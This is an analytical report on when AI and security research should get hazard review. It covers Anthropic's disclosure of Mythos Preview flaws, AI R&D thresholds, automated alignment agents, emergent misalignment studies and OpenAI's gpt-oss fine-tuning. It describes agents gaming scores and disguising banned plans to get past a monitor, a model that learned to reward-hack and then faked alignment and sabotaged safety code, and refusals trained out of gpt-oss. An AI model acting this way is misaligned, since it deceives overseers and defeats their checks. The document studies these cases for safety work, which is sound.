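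The rules on timing come from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company had last updated on 6 March, a month before the announcement:

1. Anthropic tells the maintainer as soon as possible.
2. It aims to share details publicly after 90 days or when a patch (a fix) comes out, whichever is first.
3. After a patch, it generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

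A maintainer who received a report on 7 April and released a patch on 17 April could therefore expect the full details around 1 June. If the maintainer released no patch, Anthropic could publish from 6 July. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of the report (90 plus 45), or by 20 August in this example.

Under the policy, a maintainer close to a fix can get 14 more days, and Anthropic can also adjust a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex. The target for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting is seven days. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

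In practice, the public record fell behind. In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline. This was not necessarily a breach, because the policy allows exceptions. VulnCheck also argued that the policy contradicts itself about when details should appear. The wording is confusing, since Anthropic promises "details" when a patch comes out and "full technical details" 45 days later. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of findings from 22 May until about the start of September.

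Anthropic's partners also kept their findings confidential at first. An Anthropic spokeswoman cited in Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* said the partners had asked for this. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that the company began letting them publish in May.

### A test score for the same model

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

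The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, modelled on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

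Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. For the same reason, its results don't show that the model can automate operations against "reasonably hardened targets", which is one part of OpenAI's High threshold. Anthropic's own findings are stronger evidence for the other part, on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI's framework does not apply to Anthropic's models, but if it did, Mythos Preview would probably have reached High on that basis, and might even have come close to Critical, the tier OpenAI later gave its own GPT-6 Astra.

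The two publications carried very different risks. An attacker would learn from the institute's results that a model they couldn't use was good at breaking into practice networks, but they could use the findings Anthropic withheld to break into software that hospitals, banks and governments may be running.

### What the triggers would have done

There were really three projects here, because Anthropic had to train the model before anyone could search for flaws with it or test it.

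| | Training the model | Anthropic's search for flaws | The institute's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers knew at the start | They were building a more capable general-purpose model | They would look for unknown flaws in real software | They would run attacks in simulated systems |
| Topic trigger for cyber | Probably would not fire | Would fire | Would fire |
| Tier trigger | No tier yet | No cyber tier at Anthropic | No cyber tier at Anthropic |
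| Would a flag have come in time? | No flag | Yes, before the search and before publication | Yes, before publication |

The training project did the most to create the danger, but it would not have set off either trigger. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A reviewer who read a plan to train its successor would have had little reason to treat the project as cyber research.

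A topic trigger would have flagged both the search and the evaluation without distinguishing between them. A tier trigger would have done the same if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview in a cyber tier. It would also have flagged any Glasswing partner that published a paper on using the model to clean up its own code. But it would have missed a team that searched for flaws with a weaker public model, even though Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use.

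Pairing the domain with an effect works better. A form could ask whether the project will look for unknown flaws in software that people use, or produce new ways to exploit it. Anthropic's team would have answered yes and the institute's team no, and both could have answered before they started. But the question would also flag every student who looks for bugs in a web browser, and those students already have a procedure to follow if they find one.

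### What coordinated disclosure leaves out

That procedure, coordinated disclosure, is triggered by a specific flaw, so it doesn't require a list of topics or a model tier. It also produces few false alarms, because another specialist can usually reproduce the flaw. Anthropic (2026) pays outside security firms to check what its models find, and by 2 November the firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

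But coordinated disclosure can't begin until someone has found a flaw, and it depends on a maintainer who can fix it. A new technique for finding or exploiting flaws works on many programs, so when a paper describes one, there may be no single maintainer to notify.

AI models may also make the waiting period less protective. Once a maintainer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack users who have not installed it. Carlini and colleagues reported that this had traditionally taken a skilled researcher days to weeks for each flaw. Mythos Preview built one complicated exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, starting from public information about flaws already fixed. Withholding the technical details for 45 days does little to stop an attacker who has a model like that.

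An earlier trigger could let reviewers ask, before a search began, who would have access to the model, the search tools and the growing collection of unpatched flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629 of all those Anthropic had reported. Some of the rest are minor or were already known, but the collection would still be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic introduced many of these controls without an outside trigger. Its researchers ran the model in containers cut off from the internet, and it offers its search tools only to trusted security teams. It released the next model as Fable 5, a general version with cyber tasks blocked, and Mythos 5, a version without those blocks that only trusted partners can use. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme with three tiers of access. A university group that built a similar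 search tool around a public model might not think of such controls until it had already produced many exploits.

Reviewers could also make sure that researchers talked to maintainers in advance. During earlier work on Firefox, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser while Anthropic was still checking and submitting the first flaw. A researcher from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then got in touch and encouraged the team to send everything in bulk. Mozilla has security staff who can handle that, but a volunteer who maintains a small library probably can't. Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and reviewers could ask other teams to do the same in an early review.

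The main drawback would be delay. The flaws are already in the software, and an attacker may find them while a committee deliberates. China's ethics review normally allows up to 30 days for each stage, and a 30-day review would add a third to a 90-day disclosure period. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders would lose some of that head start while waiting for approval.

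The delay would also affect smaller projects, not just large AI ones. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched OpenBSD for flaws, an amount many university groups could afford. They also recalled the early worries about fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but they have since become essential to defenders. A cautious review board might well have delayed the first large fuzzing projects, to the detriment of the people who now depend on fuzzers.

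### Whether existing practice is enough

Some security specialists think familiar methods can handle the problem Mythos Preview poses, although they were not writing about research review. Mohammad Ahmad takes that position in the title of his article for The Conversation, which appeared in WVU ENews as *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026). The AI Security Institute also advises organisations to take conventional measures: installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs.

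In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, giving research extra scrutiny because it uses Mythos would achieve little, since attackers could do the same work with another model. But his short post includes no test results, and his claim is only about finding flaws, while the largest measured gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is in exploiting them. He also objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust its figures without seeing the details. A review process that led companies to withhold more would make that problem worse.

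Others think machines can now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, noted that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May and could confirm patches for only 97. *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's May figures, reports that several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic largely agrees, and said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

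Its later figures support this view. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 629. Since May, it had reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers had patched just over 530 more, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew by almost 3,000 in less than six months. That gap overstates the danger, because some of the reports were recent and some of the flaws may never need a fix.

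Much of the checking has also moved to the maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without review by an outside firm, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings. The model's severity ratings could help them decide which reports to check first. In April, expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports.

The evidence that maintainers are overloaded is stronger than the evidence that nothing needs to change, but it does not justify sending every cyber paper to hazard review. Reviewing a manuscript would not give maintainers more time or staff. A trigger based on scale would help them more, with review required when researchers expect to find more flaws than the maintainers can handle. A team could estimate this in advance from the number of programs it plans to search and its budget for running the model. This trigger would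 cover Anthropic's project and a university's mass search with a public model, but not the institute's evaluation or a student testing one browser. Reviewers could then ask the team to agree on a pace with maintainers and set aside money for checking and fixing flaws, and leave the paper alone unless it contained an unpatched flaw or a dangerous new technique.

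## Automated alignment research and emergent misalignment: testing the AI R&amp;D and autonomy domains

Frontier safety frameworks also treat AI research as a source of danger, because a model that can do its developers' work could bring every other hazard sooner. A topic trigger is harder to build for this domain than for biology or cyber, because nearly every paper at an AI conference is AI research, whereas most biology papers have nothing to do with dangerous viruses. Two projects show the problem. In one, AI agents looked for ways to make other models safer. In the other, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also started saying that AI should enslave humans.

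### Thresholds that measure speed

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system more capable. The thresholds set by OpenAI and the other two companies compare the pace or cost of research with a baseline.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 |
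| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI R&D, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, AI R&D | AI compresses two years of progress in aggregate AI capabilities into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates |
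| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Approximately the same total cost |

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as its example of a generational improvement. It says a fivefold speed-up would shorten such a step to about four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace. The baselines differ, but a company that tripled its pace would probably cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's.

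A single paper can hardly change such measures. Suppose that it automates a step that takes up a share *p* of all research time, and makes that step *k* times as fast. If everything else stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If the step takes 10 per cent of the time and the paper makes it instantaneous, research moves about 11 per cent faster. The paper would have to remove half of all the work to double the pace, and four-fifths to reach OpenAI's fivefold condition. But ten papers that each removed a different 5 per cent of the work would together double the pace, and none would stand out to a reviewer. A single paper therefore cannot meet these thresholds, and falling short of them does not show that it is safe.

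OpenAI's superhuman research agent and Google's automation level are closer to properties of one system, and a paper could in principle announce such a system. Its authors would know only after testing it, though, and Google's level also requires a comparison with the cost of Google's own teams. For both of its levels, Google says it may rely on information about its own progress because it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into AI R&D, but a conference does not have that information.

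The companies also find the judgement difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D threshold then in force, but said ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has sections on tests for Critical capabilities in biology and cyber, but only on tests for High capability in self-improvement.

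### Autonomy as a topic

Four of OpenAI's Research Categories describe autonomy or behaviour that would make it dangerous:

- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out enough steps without human direction to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm;
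- sandbagging, which means performing very differently in a safety test than under real conditions; and
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it or planting flaws in safety code.

OpenAI considers both a model's ability to sandbag and undermine safeguards and its propensity to do so, but the High and Critical thresholds concern only ability.

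Google's Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness also depends first on what a model can do. A model reaches this level when it can discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and get around basic oversight, well enough to put human control in doubt. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may consider the model's propensities when it does.

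A topic trigger that copied these descriptions would be narrower than "AI R&D", but it would mostly flag safety research. People who study how models sandbag or deceive their monitors are usually trying to prevent this. Some of these projects deserve a question or two, because researchers may deliberately train a deceptive model to test a detection method and then have to decide whether to release the model. But for most projects, a flag would only add paperwork to research that the frameworks depend on.

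### Agents that repair other models

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that develop training methods by themselves. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten alignment failures, meaning ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions:

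- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, which here means making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants; and
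- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
2. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
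3. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result where the others can see it.

The score measures how far the method closes the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test and reaches 0.8 after training, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 33 per cent, but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well on one test and neglecting the others.

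The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team disqualified any method that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. The August abstract described the methods as preserving general capability. A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more modest title and the wording "largely preserving".

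For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because some high scores are luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. A more useful finding for a laboratory is that giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference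 to their scores, based on 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

In a test closer to the risks the frameworks cover, the team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covers only those ten failures, so the two versions may differ much more in other ways.

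The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, sometimes in more than one way. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. But Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the same model did the research, reviewed it and investigated the cheating.

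### What the triggers would have done with the agents

When they proposed the project, the researchers knew that AI agents would design and run AI experiments with little supervision. They also had reason to expect cheating, because earlier work they cite, some of it by Wen, had found it. They could not know how well the agents would do.

A topic trigger for AI R&D would have flagged the proposal on any reading, because automated AI research is exactly what that domain covers. A trigger for OpenAI's Research Categories might have flagged it as well, since the agents worked on deception and power seeking. In either case, the flagged project would have been one meant to improve safety.

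Whether a tier trigger flags this project depends on which model it covers. The models in the main experiments had between about 2 and 7 billion parameters and came from developers such as Alibaba and Microsoft. Nobody would expect any of them to be near an AI R&D threshold. If the trigger covers models that a team uses, the relevant model is Opus 4.8, but the trigger would have to be based on its AI R&D tier. If Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4.8 because of biological weapons, a trigger that ignored the reason would have flagged this project and every team that used the model for routine work such as formatting a spreadsheet.

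Either flag would have come before the agents ran and before Anthropic released the harness, the software that organises their work. The release is the decision most worth reviewing, because someone could replace the safety tests with tests of general capability and have the agents search for ways to raise those scores. The drug company did something similar when it changed the sign on its toxicity score. Repurposing the harness would take more work, because its training time and monitor rules suit small safety experiments, but a reviewer could have asked about the possibility at the proposal stage.

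The usual hazard review might miss the other risk, which does not require a malicious reader. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. The agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing tests, so that the tests would determine whether a fix works. Reviewers of such a paper would need to ask what a developer might wrongly conclude from it, as well as what an attacker could do with it.

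### A surprise from insecure code

In the second project, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discusses ethics, politics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised violent dictators, and others recommended dangerous actions to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, showed the same effect more weakly.

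Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, and it seems to matter whether the assistant appears to be harming someone who trusts it.

The journal version, *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It reports that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, and describes the effect as an unexpected phenomenon that the group had observed in earlier work.

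*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Misalignment rates reached up to 40 per cent, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified internal patterns associated with the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, including one linked to toxic characters. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect.

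Emergent misalignment can also arise without deliberately bad data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and to sabotage code for safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the faking and sabotage, presumably because cheating was no longer evidence of what kind of assistant it was.

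### Would anyone have flagged it?

A proposal for the original experiment would have described fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws. A broad cyber trigger might have fired, and a software security specialist would have found a few thousand ordinary programming mistakes in the training data. An AI R&D trigger, read literally, would have fired because fine-tuning is AI research. OpenAI's category for undermining safeguards is closest to the eventual result, but nobody had a reason to mention it at the start.

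The tier trigger would not have prompted a review. In April 2025, two months after the first version of the paper, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. GPT-4o was therefore below High, and the fine-tuned version would normally have been classified the same way. Retesting it would not have helped, because the training changed what the model was inclined to do, and a test of whether it can help a novice make a weapon does not measure that.

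As with the mousepox virus, only the result could have prompted a review for the right reason. But missing this project did little harm. The paper is of very little use to an attacker, since anyone who can fine-tune a model and wants an abusive one can train it on abusive text. It also gives developers a warning they can act on. A specialist would probably have cleared the paper in an afternoon, and a long delay would have held up work on preventing the effect.

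Other surprises may be more harmful, so an AI laboratory could adopt a milder version of the American duty to stop and report. A team would tell a reviewer if training had clearly changed a model's behaviour in an area unrelated to the training data. The team would notice such a change only if it tested for it, and many fine-tuning projects test little beyond the task they trained for.

Chen and colleagues show how to check for side effects of training with little effort. Because correcting one failure can make another worse, they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures in their experiment on the early Opus 4.8. They cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which found that training a model to answer consistently can entrench bad tendencies it already has. Running a standard set of tests before and after training would reveal many such side effects, but not kinds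 of failure for which no test exists. Chen and colleagues name this as the first weakness of their approach.

### A narrower reading of AI R&D

Read literally, the AI R&D domain covers better training algorithms, cleaner datasets, faster chips and most other machine-learning research. Suppose it flags 8,000 of a hypothetical 10,000 conference papers, including all ten hazardous ones. Only one in 800 flagged papers would be hazardous, and reviewers would still have to check 80% of the papers.

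A narrower version would flag a project that "automates a step of training a stronger model". This would exclude the emergent misalignment paper, which did not automate any training step. It might include the automated researchers, depending on what "stronger" means.

| Project | Stronger than the AI doing the work | Stronger than before the training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 improves the safety of small open models | No | No |
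| Sonnet 5 improves the safety of an early Opus 4.8 | Yes | No |
| An agent raises the general capability of a small model | No | Yes |
| A program automatically chooses training settings | Does not apply | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | No | No |

If "stronger" refers to the AI doing the work, the trigger singles out the experiment most like an AI system building its successor. But this depends on a small difference in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, where Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. After a modest correction to either score, the trigger might no longer apply, even though the experiment would be just as risky.

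If it refers to the same model before training, the trigger better matches the concern about faster progress and does not flag safety work. But the trigger would flag programs that choose training settings automatically, which engineers have used for years. It would also miss a harness that improves safety today but could improve capability after a small change.

A better question for the form might be whether the project will release a system that, if someone changed the score it optimizes, could raise a model's general capability without a person choosing the experiments. Chen's team would probably have had to answer yes. Betley's team would have answered no, as would the makers of most tools for choosing settings, because those tools only search a range that a person has set. Researchers could answer from their plans, without knowing anyone's tier or estimating the pace of the field. More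 projects would answer yes as more laboratories build research agents, so in a few years this question too might be of little use.

### Publishing or withholding

The argument for withholding such systems starts with the danger of the process they speed up. In a post covered by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. It warned that if AI did more of the research without sufficient safeguards, people might struggle to monitor or direct it and could lose practical control. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models at its AI R&D levels than for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks.

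Google also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A harness is a workflow of this kind, so publishing one may reveal more of what drives acceleration than its modest code suggests. A system built for safety research might work even better for capability research. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment could fall behind because feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

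But withholding this harness would have achieved little. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already released an agent that automates safety training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) had published code for agents that study how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The large AI companies can build their own versions. Secrecy would most affect university groups and small developers, whom Anthropic says it wants to help align their own models.

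Outsiders also need to check the claims, because only people at a few firms can study an unreleased model such as the early Opus 4.8, and those firms benefit from the conclusion that automated alignment works. With the code, another laboratory can repeat the main experiments on open models and replace the Claude monitor with a different one or with human reviewers. This would directly check for the unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. An embargo like Google DeepMind's six-month one would help rivals slightly less, but it would also prevent outsiders from examining a flawed safety method while its owner was using it.

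For the two papers here, the arguments for publication are clearly stronger. The arguments against publication would be stronger for a harness that raised general capability much faster than any public one, especially if it ran on models that anyone can download. The agents in Chen's experiments depend on Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can still watch for misuse and cut off access, but nobody could do that if people ran both the harness and the model on their own computers. In that case, a reviewer could ask the authors to withhold the code that runs the agents but publish the methods the agents found, the tests and the record of cheating.

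## The gpt-oss study: a model whose tier was the research question

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model, train it further and share the result, and the company can't withdraw it. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it wanted to know whether the larger one could reach the High tier. Testing the finished model would not have settled this, because attackers could change it afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber, and then tested how dangerous those versions were.

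### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then gave one version extra training on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking exercises. The team left out self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the High level in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

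The study compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model below High in both domains. In biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 helped show whether gpt-oss could reach High, and the comparison with the open models showed whether releasing it would add much to what attackers already had.

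The table combines results from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two | One point above in the paper, below in the model card |
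| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | – | 3 points below |
| Complete attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | – | Both 0% |

The paper and the model card disagree about the second test probably because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss.

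Most of the gain in biology came from ending the refusals and from access to a browser. On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed because of ordinary problems such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

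OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI also asked three outside parties to criticise the method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. The first results they saw came from a different model, o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory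 procedures.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review, and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve that account. OpenAI had limited METR's review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8.

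The main disagreement was about what High means in practice. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process", and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share those thresholds. METR's discussion of this point had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, but METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request.

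The criteria mattered because the tier may have depended on a single test. According to METR, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on ProtocolQA. One recommendation to OpenAI was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded the baseline on every remaining test in that set, although it later fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench too.

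### A trigger that needs the answer first

A model's tier is the outcome of an evaluation, so a review rule based on tiers can't apply in time to the study that determines the tier. If OpenAI had sent every paper that studied a High model to hazard review, the rule would not have covered this study when the team proposed it, because gpt-oss had no tier yet. It would not have applied afterwards either, because the model turned out to be below High. If the result had been High, the rule would have applied only after the team had built a High model that no longer refused anything.

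A topic trigger would have flagged the study immediately, because the plan was to make a model as capable as possible in two domains that the framework names. The flag would have come before the team created the dangerous versions or decided how much of the method to publish, and before OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, the only one of these decisions that depended on the tier.

Few papers set out to determine a model's tier, but many research teams are somewhat unsure of the tier before they start. How much they can know in advance depends on whether they use, change or create a model, and the gpt-oss study involved all three.

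| What the paper does | What the team knows at the proposal | Example from the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model with a known tier | The tier, and the domain it applies to | o3, which served as a comparison and helped prepare training data |
| Changes a model and may raise its tier | The original's tier, if it has one, and the purpose, data and budget of the change | The versions trained for biology and cyber |
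| Creates a new model | The planned size, data and budget, and the tiers of earlier models | gpt-oss-120b |

If a form had required only "the tier of the model", the team could therefore have given the truthful but useless answer "below High", based on o3, the least worrying model in the project.

When a project changes a model, it may be hard to predict how much the model will improve, even from a detailed plan. The same team applied similar methods to the same model in biology and cyber, and made much more progress in biology. Forecasts for new models can also be wrong. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Since gpt-oss and o4-mini were about equal on general tests, the team expected this to make gpt-oss worse than o4-mini at biology. But with refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well.

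*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that other groups have had more success with filtering, and suggests that the result may depend on how a developer filters the data. A reviewer who read "we will filter the biology data" in a proposal would therefore learn little about the model's eventual tier.

### Substitutes for a missing tier

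A laboratory that wants to keep a tier trigger could give a model that has no tier yet the tier of its parent, as OpenAI roughly does for routine updates to models below High. This would not work for gpt-oss-120b, which had no parent because OpenAI trained it as a new model. The fine-tuned versions' parent was gpt-oss-120b, which had no tier yet. If OpenAI had already placed gpt-oss-120b below High, the fine-tuned versions would have inherited that tier, even though they were made to test whether that classification was safe.

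The laboratory could instead presume that a new model belongs in the same tier as similar ones. On general tests gpt-oss came close to o4-mini, which was also below High, so that comparison would not have led to a review. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent, a more capable OpenAI product that the company treated as High in biology, would have led to one. But OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, so the study had probably already begun.

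A stricter presumption would flag a project if similar models come near a threshold, just as companies sometimes assign a tier because they cannot rule it out. It would have flagged gpt-oss in biology, because o3 was already close to High, but not in cyber, where Wallace and colleagues considered all existing models well below the threshold. It would also raise more false alarms, and their number will grow as ordinary models approach High.

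Between full assessments, Google checks after each round of post-training whether the model is materially more capable than the last version it assessed. Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Google considers the model's origin and size, the kinds of data the model handles and its scores on general tests, and Google may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

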